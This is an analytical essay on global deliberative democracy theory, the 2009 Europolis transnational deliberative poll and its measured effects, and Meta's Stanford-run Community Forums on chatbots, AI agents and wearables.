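# Global deliberative democracy and its use in AI governance forums

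## Democratic legitimacy without a global state or global elections

Global deliberative democracy is a body of political theory about how decisions that cross national borders can have democratic legitimacy without a world government or world elections. Its supporters argue that this legitimacy can come from reasoned discussion among the people a decision affects. The political theorist John Dryzek has developed one of the fullest versions. Organisers of public forums on climate change, and more recently on artificial intelligence, have drawn on the same ideas.

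The theory responds to what political theorists call the global democratic deficit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes as a gap between the people who make transnational rules and the people who live under them. Dryzek, in *Global Democratization* (2011), thinks governments only weakly represent their citizens in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Ministries, rather than elected legislatures, usually deal with international organisations, and the countries that fund the International Monetary Fund dominate it at the expense of the countries subject to its decisions.

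### Deliberation, demos, legitimacy

Deliberation is non-coercive discussion in which people give reasons, listen, and are open to changing their minds. In bargaining, by contrast, each side arrives with fixed preferences and tries to get the best deal. Dryzek also asks for reciprocity, which means putting one's case in terms that people with another moral framework could accept. People's considered opinion is what they think after information and discussion, as opposed to their first answer to a pollster.

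A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who meet to learn about and discuss a public question. In a deliberative poll, one kind of mini-public, organisers survey the members individually. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations.

A demos is the group of people entitled to govern themselves together. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* (2014), points out that the word covers two separate questions, who ought to have a say and whether those people can run a democracy together. Someone who objects that there is no global demos may have either question in mind.

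*Deliberative Global Governance* (Dryzek, Bowman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. Rule is normatively legitimate when it meets good standards of justification, and sociologically legitimate when the people under it believe it is rightful. A population may therefore accept a ruler who has no right to rule. The book cites an experiment by Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson in which people were more likely to accept a decision when decision-makers clearly listened and explained than when they just followed majority opinion. This finding concerns acceptance and doesn't show that the decisions were justified. An organisation could use it to gain acceptance without giving up any control.

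### The argument, premise by premise

Dryzek's case runs roughly as follows.

1. A collective decision is democratically legitimate to the extent that the people subject to it or affected by it, or their representatives, have the right, capacity and opportunity to take part in deliberation that bears on its content.
2. Such deliberation needs no elections, no single people with a shared identity, and no world state.
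3. Every culture has practices of deliberation, so a call for more of it does not impose one region's institutions on the rest.
4. Global governance can therefore become more democratic by becoming more deliberative, provided the discussion includes the people affected and makes a difference to outcomes.

The argument depends mostly on Dryzek's first premise, which requires more than good discussion. Brassett and Smith (2007), in *Deliberation and Global Governance*, note that one can want global bodies to reason in public without wanting them to be democratic. In the liberal version they trace to John Rawls, governments give each other reasons on behalf of their peoples, and individual citizens have no claim to take part. This version does not satisfy Dryzek's premise.

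Robert Keohane, an international relations scholar at Princeton, disputes the second premise, holding that genuine democracy requires elections. Kuyper and Dryzek set out his case and answer it in *Real not Nominal Global Democracy* (2016). Keohane argues that the conditions for democracy are missing at the global level. There is no counterpart to the nation-state that can get people to give up short-term gains for collective goods, no shared identity, a weak history of the rule of law, and too little civil society. He argues that global institutions built without these conditions would be democratic in name only.

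Kuyper and Dryzek reply that Keohane makes elections part of the definition of democracy. That is fair, but Keohane could answer that their own definition leaves elections out. They also argue that states generally came before nations and created national identities afterwards. They point out that India, Canada and South Africa are democracies with several languages or ethnic groups, and that an observer applying Keohane's test around 1950 would have dismissed Germany and Japan as candidates for democracy. These examples do show that a common identity and a long legal tradition need not come before democracy. But in every case a state helped build what was missing, and the theory's appeal is that it does not require a world state.

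Their claim that democracy is a matter of degree is easier to defend. If it is right, a reform that makes a global body answer more questions, or hear a wider range of views, is a gain even if the result never resembles what Keohane would call a democracy. Valentini's position is somewhere between the two camps. She argues that global democracy is infeasible now because its preconditions are absent, but that this is no reason to stop pursuing it, cautiously.

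The third premise comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argues that voting is historically tied to Western liberal democracies, while government by discussion appears in political traditions everywhere. Dryzek and colleagues go further and call deliberation a cultural universal, though they concede that norms about who may say what vary from place to place. This matters because the first premise requires that everyone affected have a real opportunity to take part, and a society can have a tradition of deliberation without letting women, the poor or the young take part on equal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from the political theorist Eva Erman, that it is hard to see how individuals could have an equal opportunity to deliberate in such an unequal world. Sen's observation answers the charge that deliberation is a Western export,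 but it does not answer Erman's objection.

### Who counts as affected?

Dryzek's 2011 article uses both "affected by" a decision and "subject to" it on the same page to describe people, and the 2019 book joins the two phrases with "or". But the phrases describe very different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a country outside the World Trade Organization, whose inhabitants are not subject to the organisation's rules but are certainly affected by the tariff system those rules govern.

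Both criteria have problems. If only those subject to a rule get a say, then, as Valentini observes, a state may permit nuclear power stations along its border without giving the neighbours a say. If everyone affected gets a say, it is hard to determine who belongs in the group. Valentini points out that when officials keep an old tax system, they affect everybody who would have fared differently under the alternative. Who counts as affected therefore depends on which alternatives are considered, and someone has to choose those before anyone knows who is entitled to take part. *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) mentions one proposed solution, which is to give priority to the people most deeply affected.

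Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose representing discourses rather than individuals, especially where there is no well-defined demos. Discourses are shared sets of ideas and assumptions through which people make sense of an issue. A climate forum would then need someone who thinks in terms of economic growth and someone who thinks in terms of climate justice, but not a register of everyone affected by warming. This makes the task of representation finite, but it gives considerable power to whoever lists the discourses and abandons the principle that each person has an equal share of representation.

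### Is talk a sideshow?

Realists in international relations think that states compete for advantage under a constant threat of violence, with no authority above them. On that view, Dryzek's argument so far could be entirely right and still hardly matter, because citizen forums and consultations do not affect that competition.

Dryzek answers with a case from the political scientist Thomas Risse. During the talks on German reunification, Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet leadership dropped their initial position and came to believe that a united Germany would pose little threat. Realists ought to be right about a case like this, because it was a security question between rival powers. Dryzek adds that world politics should contain more persuasion than domestic politics does, since no sovereign can end the argument by command.

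The reunification case is a good answer to the claim that talk never influences those in power. But the people who changed their minds in those talks were a handful of state negotiators, and Dryzek himself says that deliberation confined to such a group is not democratic. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether talk among ordinary citizens influences those in power.

### Soup, society and system

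According to Dryzek's summary of *In place of "global democracy"* (Saward 2008), Saward welcomes new forms of accountability and representation across borders but finds them disjointed and transient, and denies that together they deserve to be called global democracy.

Dryzek calls this picture a soup, a term he borrows from Carolyn Hendriks. It includes transnational protest, celebrity spokespeople such as Bono, consultations with non-governmental organisations, media scrutiny and citizen forums. On this view, democratisation means more of these activities, with no settled relation among them or between them and the centres of power. Dryzek accepts this only as a first step. He grants that the activities could multiply without changing the basic structure of world politics.

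In the second picture, a society has norms that its members share even when they disagree about them. On this view, world politics is a contest between discourses, such as human rights against counter-terrorism or sustainable development against market liberalism. It becomes more democratic as the people it affects gain more say over which discourses are influential, and this could happen even if states kept all formal authority.

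Dryzek's third picture, the deliberative system, adds the link to particular decisions that the society picture lacks. A deliberative system consists of all the linked places where an issue is discussed and decided, from public debate to official bodies. Dryzek gives it five elements and applies them to global finance before the 2008 crash and to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer.

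| Element | Finance before the crash | Ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Public space, where people can discuss freely | Financial press echoed insiders; protest movements had other concerns | Scientists and environmental activists argued their case effectively |
| Empowered space, where actors produce collective outcomes | Belief in self-regulating markets closed off deep questioning | Governments mostly bargained, with some real exchange of ideas |
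| Transmission from public to empowered space | Missing | The image of an "ozone hole" caught negotiators' attention |
| Accountability of empowered to public space | Missing | A recognised need for states to answer for implementation |
| Meta-deliberation, or discussion of how the system itself works | Absent | Probably little |

The ozone case is the better reply to the realists because arguments that began outside government reached the negotiators. A striking image helped them get there in a way that accurate readings of seasonal fluctuations in ozone could not have. This does not trouble Dryzek, who thinks a deliberative system may need parts that are not deliberative, including the threat of disruption, without which officials might ignore the public. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a defender can excuse almost any lapse in one part by claiming that it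 helps the system as a whole.

Dryzek's system picture also somewhat weakens a standard complaint, that deliberation has no procedure for reaching a decision. In his scheme, empowered bodies make the decisions, by vote, treaty or other means, so the discussion in public space doesn't have to. Dryzek advises examining one issue at a time, such as climate, trade or piracy, before trying to describe global governance as a whole, which is closer to Saward's position than the word "system" suggests. The five elements help an observer see what is missing, but they don't show that the existing parts already work together.

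Dryzek judges a deliberative system, or a single forum within it, by three standards, which De Pryck and colleagues spell out. Deliberation is authentic if it prompts reflection without coercion, connects particular claims to general principles, and shows reciprocity. It is inclusive if the relevant interests and discourses have a meaningful and equal place in it. It is consequential if it influences collective decisions. For a forum, much of that last standard depends on uptake, meaning what the body that receives the results does because of them. De Pryck and colleagues also count a forum as consequential if it contributes to cultural change, which is much easier to claim. By the stricter standard, the record is poor. They report that policymakers often pick the recommendations they like from mini-publics, or use them to legitimize decisions already made, and that the direct policy impact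 of transnational mini-publics has been low.

### An assembly chosen by lot

The theory's most concrete proposal is a world assembly of ordinary citizens. Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz (2011) propose it in *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* as an alternative to the better-known idea of a popularly elected global assembly. They share the aims of campaigners for an elected body but think the campaigners have copied a national institution without much imagination.

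Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz prefer a global assembly chosen by lot to an elected one partly for diplomatic reasons. As De Pryck and colleagues summarise the case, the United States might not accept a rival to its own democratic institutions, and China would see competitive elections for a world body as a threat. Members chosen by lot would trouble both governments less. Global elections also raise practical problems, since nobody knows which electoral system would suit such a diverse public, and each representative would have an enormous and distant constituency. Vlerick's *Towards Global Cooperation* (2020) cites another reason from the three scholars' article, that voters would be tempted to use a world election to pass judgment on their national government. Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz want people to explore the assembly as a complement to existing institutions, not as the solution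 to undemocratic global governance.

Vlerick thinks the strongest argument for a global assembly chosen by lot is that it would take the long view. Global problems such as climate change invite free-riding, because each country gains by letting others act. They also require countries to coordinate on one of many possible policies. Politicians are badly placed to do this or to prevent free-riding. Voters punish them for policies that hurt in the short term, and unelected rulers still fear overthrow. Parties have an incentive to disagree, and leaders find it hard to retreat from a public stand. People chosen by lot have no office to keep and no public position to defend. They must also justify themselves to strangers with different interests, which makes it awkward to argue from pure self-interest, and Vlerick argues that a sense of fairness common to all cultures gives them a basis for agreement.

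The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Vlerick overlooks the fact that voters cannot hold members to account if they have no way to punish them. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Vlerick relies on World Wide Views, a project that brought together citizens in many countries to discuss climate policy, and reports that in 2015 about 79 per cent of participants wanted their country to take strong measures even if others did not. Participants gave up nothing by saying so, and Vlerick gives no earlier answers from the same people, so the figure cannot show that discussion produced the view.

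Governments could ignore the assembly's advice. Vlerick argues that as publics came to consider the process fair and the proposals good, they would press their leaders to follow the advice. This would take many rounds, and Vlerick does not promise success. People would also need to have heard of the assembly, and De Pryck and colleagues note that World Wide Views got little media coverage.

### Talking across borders or side by side

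Another problem with resting the case for a global assembly on World Wide Views is that its participants did not talk to people in other countries. In 2009, it held separate discussions on climate change in thirty-eight countries on a single day. Dryzek contrasts this with Europolis, a deliberative poll held the same year, which recruited citizens from twenty-seven countries to deliberate together about the European Union.

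Transnational deliberation brings people from different countries together to talk to each other. In parallel national deliberation, separate groups discuss the same questions in several countries, and organisers then compare the results. Parallel forums are easier to run, need no interpreters in the room, and can show how considered opinion differs between countries. But participants practise little reciprocity when they all come from the same country. Someone in a rich country can favour modest emission cuts without having to defend them to someone whose island is disappearing under the sea. Kuyper and Dryzek cite World Wide Views as the most relevant global experiment but say it falls short on this point.

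### When the rule-maker is private

For bodies that voters cannot remove as they can a government, Dryzek uses the literal meaning of accountability, which is giving an account. Dryzek and colleagues apply this to private as well as public institutions. Their examples are the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Because those who run such bodies exercise authority, they owe an explanation to the people subject to their rules or affected by them, not just to funders or member governments.

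Publishing a report is not enough to make a global institution accountable to the people it affects. Dryzek and colleagues describe the UN Security Council's monthly "dialogues" with civil society as briefings, because they lack two-way questioning. They admit that affected people usually have no way to punish a global institution. They hope that decision-makers who have to justify themselves to a critical audience will take that audience's interests into account, but nothing in the theory guarantees this.

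Dryzek and colleagues do not apply any of this to companies that build AI, so extending it to them is an inference, though a fairly small one. Dryzek's 2011 article already lists decision-making by transnational corporations among the undemocratic features of the world economy, and a company that decides what a widely used AI system will and won't do sets terms for people in many countries who had no say in them. The analogy is weakest on whether AI companies exercise "authority". The Forest Stewardship Council exists to make rules for others, whereas an AI company can say that it sells a product customers are free to refuse. That argument has some force for customers, but much less for people who are affected by the product without ever using it.

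## Deliberative polling and the 2009 Europolis experiment

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll to find out what a public would think about an issue if its members were informed and had discussed it. An ordinary poll can't do this, because most people haven't given the question much thought when they answer. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance, because studying policy takes time and one person's vote is unlikely to change anything. A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people a reason to study and discuss the issue, then records their considered opinions. *Europolis and the European public sphere* (Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, 2014) describes the result as what the public would think "under good conditions for thinking about it".

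The claim about what the public would think after deliberating can't be tested directly, because nobody can put a whole public through the same weekend. It depends on the sample resembling the public at the outset, and on participants changing their minds because of what they learned and discussed rather than because of some peculiarity of the event. Each step of the method protects one of these conditions.

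1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population. An open invitation would mostly attract people who already care about the issue.
2. Interviewers survey the sample at home. This gives a baseline, and lets researchers check whether the people who later attend differ from those who don't.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. An advisory group vets it, so that people don't reason from false information or from one side's case.
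4. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators. Organisers assign them at random, which keeps like-minded people from clustering, and the moderators try to stop confident talkers from taking over.
5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of competing experts. No single expert can then settle the matter, and participants have some say over what they find out.
6. Participants answer the survey again, each on their own questionnaire. They don't have to produce a joint statement, so there is less pressure to fall in with the majority.
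7. A control group answers the same questions without taking part in the discussion. Opinion can shift for outside reasons, such as an election campaign, and researchers can subtract that shift.

The organisers still pick the issues, the policy options and the survey questions. A different briefing or panel might lead the same people to a different considered opinion.

### Europe in one hotel

Tomorrow's Europe, held in October 2007, was the first deliberative poll to cross national borders. According to Stanford University's *Tomorrow’s Europe, the first EU-wide Deliberative Poll*, 362 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states spent a weekend in the European Parliament building in Brussels. Their discussions, held in 23 languages, covered pensions, the EU's role in the world and other issues.

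Europolis took place from 29 to 31 May 2009, a week before the European Parliament elections, so that researchers could also see whether discussion changed how people meant to vote. The topics were climate change and immigration from outside the EU. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) gives the recruitment figures. In April, interviewers dialled random telephone numbers in every member state, with a quota for each country, and surveyed 3,000 people for the main sample and 1,300 for the control group. The organisers invited 600 of the 3,000, chosen at random, and 348 came to a hotel outside Brussels. They received their expenses and a modest daily fee.

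Organisers divided the participants into 25 groups of about fourteen people. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) report in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* that every group mixed two to five nationalities. Assignment was random within limits that kept the number of languages in each room manageable, and interpreters worked in 22 languages across the event. Unlike World Wide Views, Europolis was transnational deliberation, although most participants talked at length with people from only a few other countries.

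Participants differed somewhat from people who did not attend. The *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, compares the sample with census data. About 31 per cent of Europeans had no more than a lower education, against 9.3 per cent of participants. *Europolis and the European Wide Public Sphere*, an earlier draft of the article by the organisers Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, also shows a gap in class. Some 24 per cent of participants called themselves working class, against 38 per cent of non-participants. Participants were also keener to vote and more welcoming to immigrants, but the two groups were almost identical on a left-right scale. Fishkin and colleagues think these differences are too modest to affect the results. The CORDIS summary describes the sample as highly representative, which is generous at least on education.

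### What changed

Participants learned a fair amount. Fishkin and colleagues report that the average share of correct answers to six factual questions first asked in April rose from 19.8 to 36.3 per cent by the end of the weekend. Sanders found almost no change in the control group. At the start, 6.6 per cent of participants knew that an EU "blue card", a permit for skilled foreign workers, requires a university education, and by the end 30.5 per cent did. But even then fewer than a quarter could identify the Council of Ministers as the EU's main decision-making body, so participants were still not well informed, which matters because Fishkin's claim concerns an informed public.

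Three days after the event, the organisers announced large changes in opinion. EuroPolis (2009) reported that the share who put combating climate change ahead of economic growth rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who thought of themselves as "just being from" their own country fell from 72 to 56 per cent. In the organisers' draft article, support for giving illegal immigrants access to national health care rose from 63 to 71 per cent, and support for stronger border controls fell from 66 to 59 per cent. Support for legalising illegal immigrants stayed at about 40 per cent.

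These percentages compare participants' answers before and after the weekend, with no comparison to the control group, because researchers interviewed that group only in April and August. A better measure is the difference in differences, the change among participants minus the change in the control group over the same period. The table shows this measure, calculated from Sanders's averages on scales from 0 to 10.

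| Attitude | Participants, April to August | Control group, April to August | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcoming to immigrants | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 | 0.30 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 to 5.97 | 5.60 to 5.61 | 0.61 |
| Combat climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 | 0.21 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 to 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 | 0.60 |
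| Thinks of self as European | 7.11 to 7.53 | 6.76 to 6.83 | 0.35 |
| Favourable view of the EU | 4.68 to 4.99 | 4.47 to 4.53 | 0.25 |

These effects are real but small. On the climate trade-off, just over half of the participants' shift since April also appeared among people who had not gone to Brussels. Participants' average on that question fell from 6.65 when they left to 6.32 in August, so part of the weekend's effect had worn off. After Sanders adjusted for age, education, ideology and other characteristics, taking part still added about 0.4 of a point on both immigration and the climate trade-off.

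Even this comparison is not a clean experiment, because the 348 participants chose to accept an invitation and the control group was the 729 people, out of 1,300, who answered a second survey. People who give up a weekend to talk about immigration may also be more open than most to changing their minds. The effect remained when Sanders weighted the data by gender, education and interest in politics, but he concedes that he could not directly test whether participants were more open to change.

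Most strikingly, support for the Greens rose from 8 to 18 per cent between arrival and departure, while support for the centre-right European People's Party fell from 40 to 30. Fishkin and colleagues show that participants who ended up favouring the Greens tended to hold views on climate and immigration that matched the party's programme, so the swing was not random. They found no comparable link for the other main parties, which they attribute to vague manifestos. In the manifesto extracts included in the briefing, the Greens gave definite targets for cutting emissions, while the liberals did not mention climate at all. Some of the Greens' gain may therefore have arisen because participants spent three days on two issues and only the Greens had given clear answers on both.

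### Did argument change their minds?

Fishkin and colleagues conclude from these results that Europeans can deliberate together despite differences of language and nationality. The CORDIS summary goes further and reports "no principled hurdles" to applying deliberative democracy to the EU. But a shift in opinion alone does not show that people deliberated well. Fishkin's claim requires that they changed their views because of what they learned and the reasons they heard.

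Sanders tested five possible explanations for the changes: the kind of person who attends, gains in knowledge, the quality of small-group discussion, pressure to conform to the group, and how much experts, politicians, documents and other participants had clarified people's thinking. None of them accounted for the changes. Only four of the 72 effects he estimated among participants were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one of the four ran opposite to his prediction.

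Sanders also raises the possibility that participants pick up the outlook of the organisers, who are usually liberal-minded academics, however neutral they try to be. The growth in sympathy for the EU fits this suspicion, since the EU was not one of the two topics and the European Commission helped pay for the event. However, Sanders notes that Tomorrow's Europe produced no comparably strong shift towards the EU. He suggests that its discussion of Turkish membership may have drawn attention to the EU's difficulties. To test for the organisers' influence, he proposes running otherwise identical events with a deliberately different ethos.

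However, Sanders's null result is weakened because he had to rely on participants' own ratings of discussion quality, as researchers had coded the recordings of only seven groups. Gerber and colleagues later coded 944 speeches from thirteen groups on immigration, scoring each for reasoning, respect, concern for the common good and other qualities. They found that participants changed their opinions more often when speakers backed their positions with reasons. This is better evidence that argument contributed to the opinion changes, though it covers one topic and about half the groups.

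The same study found that working-class participants were less likely to deliberate to a high standard, even though a speaker had to reach each standard only once in the whole discussion. Fishkin and colleagues had looked for domination by checking whether groups moved towards the initial views of their better-off members. Half of the shifts went that way, and only 44 per cent went towards the men's initial position, so there is no sign that privileged participants simply pulled the others towards their views. But working-class people were less likely to come to Brussels, and less likely to argue to a high standard once there. Erman objects to this kind of unequal opportunity to deliberate, which the event was designed to prevent.

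### Talking through interpreters

Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, in *Confronting European Diversity*, used recordings of four Europolis groups discussing immigration to test whether people without a common language or culture can deliberate together, which critics of EU democracy often deny. One group combined Italian and English speakers, another combined English and Bulgarian speakers, and the other two had three languages each. In the recordings, participants responded to each other across languages, often respectfully. In the survey of all participants, only 12 per cent considered language a barrier. Fiket and colleagues suggest that interpretation may even have helped, because speakers had to go slowly and everyone had to listen.

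Europolis participants also reportedly began to argue less from national interest and more from the interest of Europe. In the opening discussions, 25.9 per cent of their justifications referred to their own country or group, compared with 12.5 per cent in the last session. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last sessions contained about 25 justified statements across all four groups, so 12.5 per cent is roughly three remarks. Despite the apparent shift towards arguing as Europeans, participants were less favourable after the discussions to EU-level decisions on immigration and climate change, the two subjects they had talked about.

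In two of the four groups, the people who shared the moderator's language did most of the talking, even after Fiket and colleagues adjusted for how many speakers of each language were present. In the group of Italians, Spaniards and Swedes, which had an Italian-speaking moderator, the Spaniards did not speak at all in the final session. Fiket and colleagues conclude that the obstacles to deliberating across languages are practical and that careful design can overcome them. Their evidence supports this for Europe, although Europolis did not overcome these obstacles in every group, even with professional interpreters and trained moderators.

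### Authority over people who were not there

Olsen and Trenz (2014), in *From Citizens' Deliberation to Popular Will Formation?*, argue that even if the discussion was as good as the organisers believe, its results would not necessarily carry democratic authority. They were part of the project, since both worked at ARENA, a research centre at the University of Oslo whose team observed the event. They accept that the design can give the selected citizens an equal part and informed opinions, but doubt that this makes those citizens representatives of a wider constituency. In *The Micro–Macro Link in Deliberative Polling*, they call sound design necessary but not sufficient, and add that the problem may be worse when participants come from separate national political cultures.

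The objection has force because random selection makes participants resemble the public when they arrive, and every change of mind after that makes them resemble it less. An ordinary poll would do just as well if nobody changed their mind, but when many do, the participants no longer hold the opinions of the people they stand in for. Those people did not choose the participants, cannot remove them and never heard the arguments that persuaded them. Green support more than doubled among participants at the hotel, while the wider electorate voted a week later without having had the discussion.

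Fishkin and colleagues accept that participants will become better informed than everyone else, and say that this is the purpose of the exercise. On authority, they say the results are a recommendation, which the public can vote on or a government can act on. They cite the citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Ontario, whose task was to draft proposals on electoral reform for the ballot.

This is a good answer where voters have the last word. It is weaker where officials act directly on the results, because people outside the poll have not been persuaded, although the officials may have their own legal authority. For example, the Texas utility commission convened a series of deliberative polls on energy, and large investments in wind power followed. Fishkin and colleagues also suggest that randomly chosen bodies might make decisions as well as recommendations, as some did in ancient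 Athens. That would require another answer to Olsen and Trenz, because the bodies would no longer be only advisory.

In Europolis, nobody had to respond to the recommendation. Fishkin and colleagues list consequences among their six criteria for a European public sphere, meaning that its conclusions should connect to decisions by political actors. But they test this by asking whether participants' policy views were connected to their votes, which doesn't show that anyone in power acted on the conclusions. Fiket and colleagues quote an Italian participant who asked why the EU was not using the opportunity and complained that all that remained was a "discourse" for participants to take home.

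### From Europe to the world

The participants in Europolis already had much in common before they met. As EU citizens, they lived under a shared legal order and were about to elect the same parliament. When a French participant argued that member states should give up some sovereignty over their borders, the EU already existed to take it on. Fiket and colleagues found that participants developed a sense of being citizens together partly by criticising the experts and politicians who had failed to answer their questions. Participants in a global forum would have no common government to criticise, and it is hard to say what would take its place.

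Sampling would also be harder for a global forum. The polling company behind Europolis already ran the EU's regular opinion surveys and could recruit by telephone in every member state. The sample included 57 people from Germany and two from Luxembourg. If organisers allocated 348 places worldwide by population, there would be one for roughly every 23 million people, which is more than most countries have. A much larger sample would ease this but would need many more interpreters.

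Europolis also left out many of the people with most at stake in immigration, one of its two topics. Participants discussed how to treat immigrants from outside the EU, but only seven of the 348 were born outside it, according to the organisers' draft. The event therefore tested discussion among people who already share power over a decision. A global forum on migration would have to include both would-be migrants and voters from the countries they hope to enter, and Europolis provides no evidence about how those groups would deliberate together.

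## Company-sponsored forums on AI

Nobody with power had to respond to the results of Europolis. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used the same method since 2022, running deliberative polls called Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Meta directly controls the matters under discussion and can act on the results without anyone's permission, but it also has a commercial interest in what participants conclude.

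Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions" on difficult questions. After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries, Meta held a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Its later forums have all been about AI, including AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

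| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | Over 6,300 |
| October 2023 | Principles for how chatbots deal with users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their service | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
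| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents and where they see most value in them | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | Privacy and rules for AI wearables, such as smart glasses | India, United States | 580 |

Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives a round figure of 550 participants for that event, but the lab's two country reports give a total of 580 (319 Americans and 261 Indians).

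The 503-person event was an industry forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, it began with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. In the lab's *People Shaping AI*, associate director Alice Siu announced another industry forum for 2026 with more companies. There is no sign yet that it has taken place. Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, does not include it, and the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a call for symposium papers open until mid-July, lists only the 2025 event.

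### Software as moderator

The AI forums follow the steps of a deliberative poll, but participants meet by video in groups of eight to ten, and the AI-assisted Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaces the human moderator. The platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, takes the group through each proposal with its pros and cons, and helps the group write questions for the experts. Without it, an event the size of the 2023 forum would need a human moderator for each of more than 150 groups.

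In Europolis, people who shared the moderator's language sometimes did most of the talking. Software that allocates speaking turns may reduce that problem. At the wearables forum, over 90 per cent of participants in both countries agreed that everyone had an opportunity to take part. However, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 20 per cent of the Americans also agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In India, the figure was 50.9 per cent (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

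A habit of agreeing with survey statements may have inflated the Indian figure. Majorities of the same participants also supported letting individuals, governments and companies each decide how people use AI glasses in public. Even so, one in five American participants is a lot when the same software runs every discussion. The reports do not examine what participants had noticed.

The platform also did not put people from different countries in the same discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum as "four independent deliberations", each in its own language, so Brazilians and Germans, for example, did not debate each other. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the five countries in the 2024 forum also deliberated separately, as did the Indians and Americans at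 the wearables forum. These were parallel national deliberations, like World Wide Views. Yet Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the forums bring people from all over the world together "to discuss and debate with each other".

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Meta chose the 2023 forum's four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, which people join by choice, whereas Europolis started from random telephone numbers. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. 1,545 people took part, or 9.4 per cent of those interviewed and 39 per cent of those invited.

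YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues say the results are therefore generalisable to that population. But this weighting does not correct for curiosity about AI, and about 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured some of the main proposals after deliberation.

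| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | 23.6 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
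| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63.4 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 |

Participants would accept many chatbot behaviours as long as the user knew about them. They were less sure how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine. No option won a majority, and support for a reminder with every response fell from 33.6 to 19 per cent in the United States and from 21.6 to 6 per cent in Spain. Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations, unless those perspectives were inconsistent with human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that exception, support was between 30 and 44 per cent.

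Most of these majorities existed before deliberation. For example, at least two thirds of participants in every country already favoured the use of past conversations if the user is informed. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion is also a considered one if it has survived the counterarguments. That is fair, but Meta could have learned much the same about such questions from an ordinary poll.

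Broxmeyer's summary makes the forum sound more transformative than it was. She writes that the deliberations increased agreement with the use of past conversations if people are informed, but agreement rose in Spain and the United States and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. She also writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". In the results tables, 20.5 points is a gain in knowledge, the rise in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up. The largest shifts on policy proposals were about 16 points.

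### Subtracting the control group

Chang and colleagues also report the difference in differences, which is the participants' change minus the control group's. It measures the forum's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. This assumption is more plausible here than in Europolis, because everyone in the 2023 control group had also expressed interest in taking part. But most of those invited did not come, so those who gave up their weekend may still have been unusual.

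One result from Germany shows why the control group's change should be subtracted from the participants' change. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69 that is highly significant in a before-and-after test. But the control group's support also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02, a drop of 0.50. The estimated effect of the forum is therefore only −0.19, which is not statistically significant.

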